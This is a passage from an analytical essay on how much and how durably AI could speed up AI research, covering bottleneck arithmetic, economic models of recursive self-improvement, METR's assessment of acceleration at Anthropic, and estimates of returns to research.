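The previous two sections assumed that AI research would become many times faster. Some computer scientists and economists doubt this, or think it is a long way off. They accept that AI can do much of the work of research, but they expect the remaining work to slow down the rest. A modest speedup could still widen the lag if rivals didn't get it, but the leader wouldn't make years of progress in a few months.

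### The part that stays slow

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster a research project can run, even if there is little of it. If five days of a 100-day project are spent on such work, the project can run at most 20 times as fast. To run 100 times as fast, it would have to finish in one day, so AI would have to speed up more than 99 of the 100 days of work, because the sped-up work also takes some time.

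| Share of the work that stays at human speed | Overall speedup if the rest is 10 times faster | If the rest is 100 times faster | If the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI better at tasks it already does soon adds little to the overall speed of research. If 10% of the work stays at human speed, making the rest 100 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 9.2, and making the rest infinitely fast raises that only to 10. But cutting the share of work left at human speed from 5% to 1% raises the maximum overall speedup from 20 to 100.

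Software engineering shows how much of a job can stay slow when AI speeds up the rest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's job. If so, instant coding and debugging would make engineers 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the job is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into other systems and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan thinks this work may grow as AI produces more code.

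People who expect a small speedup in AI research point to several kinds of work that could stay slow. One is judging what to try. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Checking results also takes time, since a change that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out can take a long training run. New data may have to come from experts or customers. Teams also have to coordinate to share out chips, combine their changes into one model and decide whether it is safe to release.

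Unreliable AI adds to the work that people have to check. Narayanan's group at Princeton measured AI agents released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always fails at the same 30% of tasks can safely do the other 70% alone, but if it fails at random 30% of the time, someone has to check everything it does.

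The arithmetic is certain, but the share of the work that AI can't speed up is a guess, and a small change in that guess greatly changes the limit on how much faster research could get. Someone who puts the share at 10% and someone who puts it at 1% nearly agree about what AI can do, but the first would calculate a limit of a tenfold speedup and the second a hundredfold one.

### Quick gains that run out

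AI might also speed up research only briefly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. In this model, AI agents are like robots that pick quickly but reach only the lower apples, while people pick more slowly but can reach all of them.

Let λ be the share of apples within the robots' reach. Let *x*_H and *x*_A be the amounts spent on people and agents, and let *r*_H and *r*_A be the rates at which each finds apples. Then:

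apples remaining = λe^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*_H*x*_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which agents and people can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose agents can reach half the apples, and a month's spending buys a picking rate of 1 from agents or 0.1 from people. After three months, agents working alone would have picked about 48% of the apples, and people working alone about 26%. People would catch up during the seventh month. After a year, people would have picked about 70%, and agents about 50%, which is nearly everything they can reach.

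In this model, each new AI system brings a jump in progress, and then the pace falls back to what people can manage. Running the same agent twice doesn't give twice the benefit, because the first run has already found most of the improvements that agent can find. A better system can find more, which brings another jump. If new systems come out often enough, the jumps might look like steady progress.

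Cunningham and Shetty, who measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Progress would keep accelerating if each doubling of task length led to improvements that more than doubled it again in the next generation. This would require many undiscovered improvements that are slightly too hard for current agents to find.

Some of the evidence for this view comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let an AI agent work on the training code for a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together gave an improvement of about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes, but they were mostly adjustments to settings. In a public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the AI contributions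 saved about 1% each, whereas Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because Muon came when the record was still above 30 minutes and there was more left to improve. The evidence is also from spring 2026, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. It supports the idea that agents find easy improvements first, but it is of little use for judging how hard an improvement they can find now.

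*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related way progress could stall. Training a model depends on several algorithms, and AI may be good at improving only some of them. Suppose training takes 100 units of computing power, split equally between two processes, and each month AI halves the amount the second process needs. The total falls to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, but never below 50. Efficiency rises by 33% in the first month and by only 6% in the fourth.

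If AI improves only one of the two processes that AI progress depends on, the result is a growth spurt. Progress could even speed itself up for a while, but it then stalls unless AI also starts improving the other process. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If a follower's AI has the same strengths and weaknesses as the leader's, the follower goes through the same spurt later and stalls at the same point.

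### Better data or better algorithms

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name, because the efficiency gains it refers to include gains from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of these gains come from better data. Qwen3, a Chinese model, has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to their training data. Llama 2 was trained on mostly random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger collection with huge numbers of artificial maths, coding and multiple-choice questions. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

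If Millidge is right that data has mattered most, a company could have a million AI researchers inventing algorithms and still be short of data. Millidge admitted to arguing mainly from experience, and proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data to see whether the design or the data makes more difference.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a similar test. The experimenters trained a small model on each combination of public model design and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better designs 3.7 times. The combined gain was less than the product of the two. Training the newest design on the newest data was about 15 times as efficient as training the oldest design on the oldest data, an improvement of 1.57 times a year over six years.

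This result supports Millidge's claim for small models, but it may not carry over to the largest ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps it more. Many design improvements were meant to make very large training runs possible, and an experiment with small runs can't measure the value of those improvements. The test also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, while many of the gains of the last two years came from later stages.

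Even if most progress does come from data, AI might speed that up too. The datasets in the experiment were mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could make such selections by trying different data and testing the resulting models. But the limited supply of existing text limits how much filtering can help. Recording how a surgeon reasons about real patients takes the surgeon's time, however fast the researchers are. The data argument is therefore strongest for abilities that AI can't learn from existing text or from exercises it makes and marks itself.

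### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work well. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around the assembly line, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI.

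Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how quickly AI spreads through the economy, so AI research could become very fast without proving them wrong. But they also think that some limits on building powerful AI lie outside the technology, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they say that an AI can't overcome these limits by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

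One such limit is that AI may have to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, where failures do damage and learning is slow. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with forecasts in which AI develops mostly inside a laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars took about 20 years to develop.

AI research is closer to the laboratory case than most jobs are. Apart from the slow collection of new data, nearly all of it happens on computers inside companies that want to automate it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. That isn't obviously true of hospitals, which have to follow regulations whatever their competitors do. It is more convincing for AI research, where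 developers can use a new system before it goes on sale.

In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan accepted that a company could get an AI system to build its own successor, but doubted that this would mean much. The system might just try many small changes and keep the ones that worked, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are the settings of a training run). That would be very different from replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expected AI to improve most at things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and thought it was nowhere near making the great creative leaps of human science. His doubt about creative leaps looks less secure now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But proofs are also easy to check, so those results don't show whether AI can judge which research is worth doing.

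Cunningham and colleagues model AI that improves in this uneven way. Their model separates the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ability is needed to keep the feedback going, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broader abilities did not, perhaps because those depended on data that was hard to get. A developer might train a given AI model at a hundredth of the old cost but still be unable to train one that was much better at running a company.

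In that case, the leader could be years ahead in algorithmic efficiency while its systems were only slightly better at most work. Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification. Many mathematics and programming tasks are easy to check, and progress on them could eventually spread to other work.

### Getting past the bottlenecks

A slow task limits the speedup only while it stays slow, and a company has good reason to speed it up. If coding takes almost no time, programmers can help check results or plan experiments. In the 100-day project, the five slow days would become two and a half if twice as many people could share the work equally. Adding people wouldn't help if the five days were spent waiting for a single training run.

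Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can move its budget to the tasks where money helps most. How much AI speeds up research depends on how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one task can't make up for another at all. Jones assumes that a third of spending already goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, and considers AI that is infinitely good at every task it can do, including everything those machines do.

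| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speedup if tasks can't replace one another | Largest speedup with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 |

The middle column applies the same fixed-share arithmetic to spending instead of time. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, the remaining 10% account for a fifteenth of the original budget, so progress per dollar can rise at most 15 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 225 times, although people still do the same share of the tasks. Moving effort between tasks therefore helps enormously if, for example, thousands of cheap experiments can partly make up for poor judgement about which ones to run. Jones thinks this kind of AI could make progress enormously faster in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, but perhaps only modestly faster in drug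 development. AI research falls between the two, because its experiments need computing power.

AI could also take over the slow tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that about 87% of American businesses' productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with continued improvement in the machines they already had. Most of the gains came from giving machines new tasks, so it would be a mistake to treat today's list of human tasks as fixed.

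Their forecasts still have growth accelerating slowly, because the tasks that people keep doing hold back the rest. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These forecasts cover the whole economy, including farms, building sites and hospitals. AI research involves much less physical work, so its last human tasks could be automated far sooner.

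For research to speed up greatly, AI has to learn the last tasks that people still do, and judgement may be the hardest. Researchers learn it partly by seeing which large, risky projects succeeded, and even a leading company takes on few of those each year. But the speedup could stay modest for a long time and then rise suddenly. If people still do 10% of the work, research can run at most ten times as fast. One new model that took over nine tenths of that remainder would raise the limit to 100 times.

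Finally, researchers might find ways to do without a slow task. Instead of testing an idea in a large training run, an AI might predict the result from small runs or from theory. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) explains that this could work only if the results of different ideas are related. Researchers could then learn something about all the other ideas from a few tests, and a better thinker would need fewer tests. If the results are unrelated, the only way to find a good idea is to test it. Replacing large runs with small ones also requires that what works in a small model keeps working in a large one.

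Simulations might also replace slow lessons from the real world. In Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra suggested that an AI trained on games, code and simulated tasks might learn general skills that also worked in messier settings. Narayanan agreed that strong evidence of this would count against his view. When Cotra asked what he would think if AI companies began letting their own systems lead teams and move large amounts of money, he said that would substantially change his mind about much of what they had discussed.

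## How much faster AI research could run

No company has automated all of its AI research yet, so nobody can measure how fast research would run at such a company. Estimates come from thought experiments and interviews with researchers. Some measurements also exist now that AI does part of the work, but most measure something other than progress.

### Three companies with the same chips

It is hard to predict what a company would achieve with far more research labour than any company has ever had, but it may be easier to predict how badly one would do with far less. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt with help from Eli Lifland, uses this idea. It imagines three companies that each get the equivalent of ten million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, running for a year.

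| Company | Time | Researchers | Their quality | Chip-years for each year of one researcher's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | No better than today's median | About 650,000 |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Today's mix | 2,500 |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All as good as today's best | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers that are 50 times as fast as people, partly because they don't sleep.

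Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about five weeks, a tenth of its year, to match what SlowCorp achieved. If so, the extra time, staff and talent make NormalCorp at least ten times as productive as SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp, in turn, has 50 times as much time as NormalCorp and better researchers, and its staff is 50 times as large instead of 5 times. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20.

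Anyone who expects automation to make little difference to a leading company's research should also expect 800 middling researchers with the same chips to get nearly as much done in a week as the company does in a year. If they don't, they have to explain why going from those researchers to the company would matter so much more than going from the company to an automated one.

The two steps might differ for several reasons. People on large teams get in each other's way, so each extra researcher adds less. Greenblatt allows for this by assuming that going from 800 to 4,000 researchers multiplies labour by 5^0.7, or about 3.1, and that going from 4,000 to 200,000 multiplies it by 50^0.3, or about 3.2. A week is also an unnaturally short time for people to start and finish a project, which may make SlowCorp look worse than it should. And SlowCorp loses its most brilliant researchers, while AutomatedCorp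 gets many more researchers of that calibre but nobody better. If most progress comes from a few exceptional people, losing them would slow research more than adding others like them would speed it up.

Another objection is that companies already try to balance their spending on chips and staff, so adding much more research labor without more chips might help little. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water wouldn't help much. Greenblatt replies that AI research used over ten million times as much computing power in 2025 as around 2012, so it can work with very different mixes of chips and staff. That is a fair point, since researchers in 2012 made important discoveries with very little computing power. But they worked on much smaller models than the ones companies need to improve now.

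AutomatedCorp would have the same difficulty. It would have only one chip-year for each year of a researcher's work, instead of 2,500, so it would have to learn mostly from small experiments, whose results don't always carry over to large models. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2, so a company that tested the method only on small models could have discarded it.

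Greenblatt expects small experiments to be much more informative by then, because better algorithms would let a company train a model roughly as good as GPT-4 in a week on about 100 chips. That would address the GPT-2 example, but it wouldn't help with methods that only work in models far larger than GPT-4, the kind a leading company would be trying to build.

The formula in the first section gives a similar answer. If AutomatedCorp's time multiplies its labour by 50 and its staff multiply it by another 3.2, its labour speedup is about 160. Raising that to the power 0.55 gives a progress speedup of about 16. This isn't independent support, because the formula is also Greenblatt's.

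### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, before AI agents did much research, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the similar case described in the first section, with 30 fast copies of each employee. Their estimates of the pace of AI research ranged from about 2 to 20 times normal.

| Researcher | Speedup of one large project | Speedup over 3 to 5 years' worth of progress | Speedup over 10 or more years' worth |
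|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 for ten years' worth, 3 for thirty |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | No estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | No estimate | 20 for sixty years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 | 5 to 10 |

Researcher 4 thought the speedup would shrink over time, while researchers 1 and 5 thought it would grow. They also disagreed about how much AI could get out of each experiment. Researcher 3 thought running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times as fast, while researcher 1 put the gain at 5%. Their estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips better varied even more, from 5% to a hundredfold.

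These answers aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's, because he estimated only how fast algorithms would improve. The interviewees estimated the pace of AI progress as a whole, assuming that the chip supply grew as usual and that there were extra chips to run the AI staff. The interviewers also spoke to only five people, from their own professional networks, and Forethought thinks these five best represent researchers who already expected fairly quick progress.

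The first section applied the formula to the full 900-fold increase in labour and got a speedup of 42, about twice the highest answer. But if 30 copies are worth only 2.8 times as much as one (30^0.3), the increase in labour is 83-fold and the progress speedup is about 11. So much of the disagreement may be about how well thousands of copies can work together.

### What companies report about their own speed

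Many reports of faster research rely on people's own estimates. In a 2026 METR survey, respondents put their speedup at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026 about Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

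People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. A commenter in an online discussion of the trial, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, points out that developers in this position typically think AI has sped them up. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

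A fourfold increase in output on particular projects is also less than a full fourfold labour speedup, which Redwood Research considered very unlikely at the time.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. AI also makes it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This didn't save Anthropic four years of research, because it wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

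Another measure is the share of the work that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a way to track this. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents from July. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude judged how much of the work AI did. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. In August, Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

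The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, even though Claude was judging its own contribution. But these figures don't show how much faster the research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, though, and the measure doesn't include how much time that saved.

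OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used for coding agents grew a hundredfold. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Either way, the figure measures how much the company uses its agents, not how much it benefits from them.

A company could write eight times as much code while finding better methods only slightly faster, so none of these figures measures how much AI has sped up progress. There is also no identical company without AI to use as a comparison.

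### The closest thing to a measured progress speedup

The best available substitute is to look at how quickly a company's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this using internal data. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

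METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

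METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If that is right, Anthropic would have improved its models at 1.18 times the old pace without AI, rather than 1.9 times. AI would therefore have made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

Its methods must have sped up by more than that, because part of the progress came from using more computing power. If software accounts for two fifths of AI progress, as estimated in the first section, methods improved about 2.5 times as fast as they would have without AI. If it accounts for two thirds, they improved about 1.9 times as fast. This is a rough conversion of an uncertain guess, but probably the best estimate of today's progress speedup.

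Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the labour speedup from METR's result. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, assumes that AI has doubled the overall pace, which requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so the labour speedup must be about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements have already been made and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

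Applied to the smaller speedup in methods of 1.9 to 2.5 times, the same square-root rule gives a labour speedup of about 3.6 to 6 times. The fourfold figure from March may have been too high then, but a similar figure is quite plausible now.

Outsiders can't check why METR attributes so much of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, published before METR's report, suggested that the jump in capability with Mythos Preview might come from a larger model with more training compute, in which case progress could slow again. METR's finding about training compute counts against this explanation, but the detailed figures aren't public.

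Test scores can also rise faster for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of the tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is roughly twice as many doublings per year. The article predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

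When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. This difference is weak evidence that Anthropic is pulling away. If two developers had been moving at the same speed and now moved at 1.9 and 1.4 times that speed, the slower one would fall about four months further behind every year. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its own internal tests.

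Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

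### When AI does the whole project

The thought experiments assume AI that can do everything the best researchers do. Current systems can already do some kinds of research projects with almost no human help, but not others.

AI does extremely well when the goal is clear and it can measure its own progress. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

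In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, a problem that AutomatedCorp would also face.

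The most important parts of training a new model are harder to hand over to AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to them entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might do so soon. AI may also be getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone wrong, and had an AI judge compare the researcher's next step with Claude's suggestion. The judge preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

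AI can speed up research a lot without doing whole projects, because a company's staff can work with it. A researcher can choose a promising idea, have AI write the code and run the tests, and reject a bad conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes much the same division of work. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

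### How earlier forecasts have held up

In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave it 8%.

The study measured progress in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model with older algorithms, after spending about three months adapting them. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. The measure includes growth in spending on chips as well as better methods.

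METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from test scores, so it doesn't directly test the forecasts. It also covers only one company, and the estimate for all developers was only 1.4. But if Anthropic's overall progress has almost doubled, it is nearly halfway from its old pace to triple that pace, with about three years left before the end of 2029. The superforecasters' 8% now looks too low, and the experts' 20% probably does too.

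More recent forecasts were also too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to the same article, data from public models alone could still fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but the newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after METR's report, Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon. This is a large change for Christiano, who once thought a gradual takeoff most likely, though many people remain sceptical.

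### How large a speedup to expect

The evidence best supports an estimate that today's AI makes methods improve about twice as fast at Anthropic as they would without it, though anything from slightly above one to about three times is plausible. The labour speedup is probably between three and ten times. Other developers may be moving at a similar speed, but nobody has published an equally detailed assessment of them.

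The lowest estimates of the speedup from full automation now look too low. Researcher 1 expected a fully automated company to progress at 1.5 times the normal pace. METR's figures suggest that AI has already made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6 times as fast while leading only a quarter of the research. Handing the rest to much more capable AI would probably add a noticeable further speedup.

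A reasonable range for the progress speedup soon after full automation is about 5 to 20 times. The top is Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp. The bottom assumes that a shortage of chips holds research back much more than the formula suggests. If progress rises with labour to the power 0.3 instead of 0.55, AutomatedCorp's labour speedup of 160 gives a progress speedup of only 4.6. Both ends could be wrong, since nobody knows whether either exponent still applies to a company with a hundred times as much labour as any has today.

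If hardware keeps improving at its old pace and software accounts for two fifths of AI progress, then making software progress 5 to 20 times as fast would make overall progress about 2.6 to 8.6 times as fast. Most interviewees expected a speedup close to that, though researcher 3 expected 20 times.

A company might not reach these speeds at first. The first AI systems able to do all the research may need so much computing power that the company must run fewer of them, and more slowly, than AutomatedCorp does. Greenblatt expects their number and speed to increase quickly after that as the cost of running them falls.

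## Whether faster research would keep accelerating

A company that automates its research and becomes ten times as fast might later slow down, hold that pace or keep speeding up. Each improvement gives it more or better AI researchers but leaves fewer easy improvements for them to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra research labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty. Anthropic's pace recently doubled, but that doesn't show which would happen, because the company was also adding staff and chips.

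### More researchers but harder problems

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers make the AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest ideas have already been found. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how many more it takes.

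| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54 (three times as many each time) | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Progress fizzles out |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 (twice as many each time) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 (1.5 times as many each time) | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Progress keeps accelerating |

The number of researchers doubles each time, so the next doubling comes sooner only if it requires fewer than twice as many papers as the last one. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so something would have to stop the process before then.

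The economist Charles Jones published a more general model in 1995 to explain economic growth, and most work on this question uses some version of it. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the rate of improvement is:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

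growth rate = R^λ / A^β

With a fixed human staff, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A:

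growth rate = A^(λ − β)

The ratio λ/β, usually written *r*, is the returns to research, or how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As efficiency rises, growth slows down if *r* is below 1, stays at the same rate if *r* is 1, and keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1. In the table, *r* is about 0.6 in the top row, 1 in the middle and 1.7 at the bottom.

Even with *r* above 1, the acceleration can be gradual. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation with λ − β at 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth about 31% faster, and the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the tenfold rise takes about 17 months. A company that started out five times as fast would achieve the same tenfold rise in about three and a half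 months.

Progress can also be very fast while it slows down. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought considers that roughly similar to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware combined. A leader could therefore greatly extend its lead over a follower that hadn't automated its research, even without self-sustaining acceleration.

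### Estimating the returns to research

Before AI does all the work, researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields, using the number of researchers as a rough measure of effort. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. The image recognition data are the best, but even there the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4.

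Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers got more computing power every year, which let them try ideas that a fixed stock of chips might not allow. They thought a self-sustaining acceleration was reasonably likely, but weren't confident.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more detailed estimate for Forethought in August 2025. They started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it in five steps.

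| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines with easy new ideas to try on them | 1.7 |
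| Researchers use up many of the easier improvements before full automation | 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly above 1, and it depends heavily on the doubling in the second row. Davidson and Houlden based that doubling on small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the doubling, *r* would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. To reflect the uncertainty, they used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance of an initial acceleration at about 60%.

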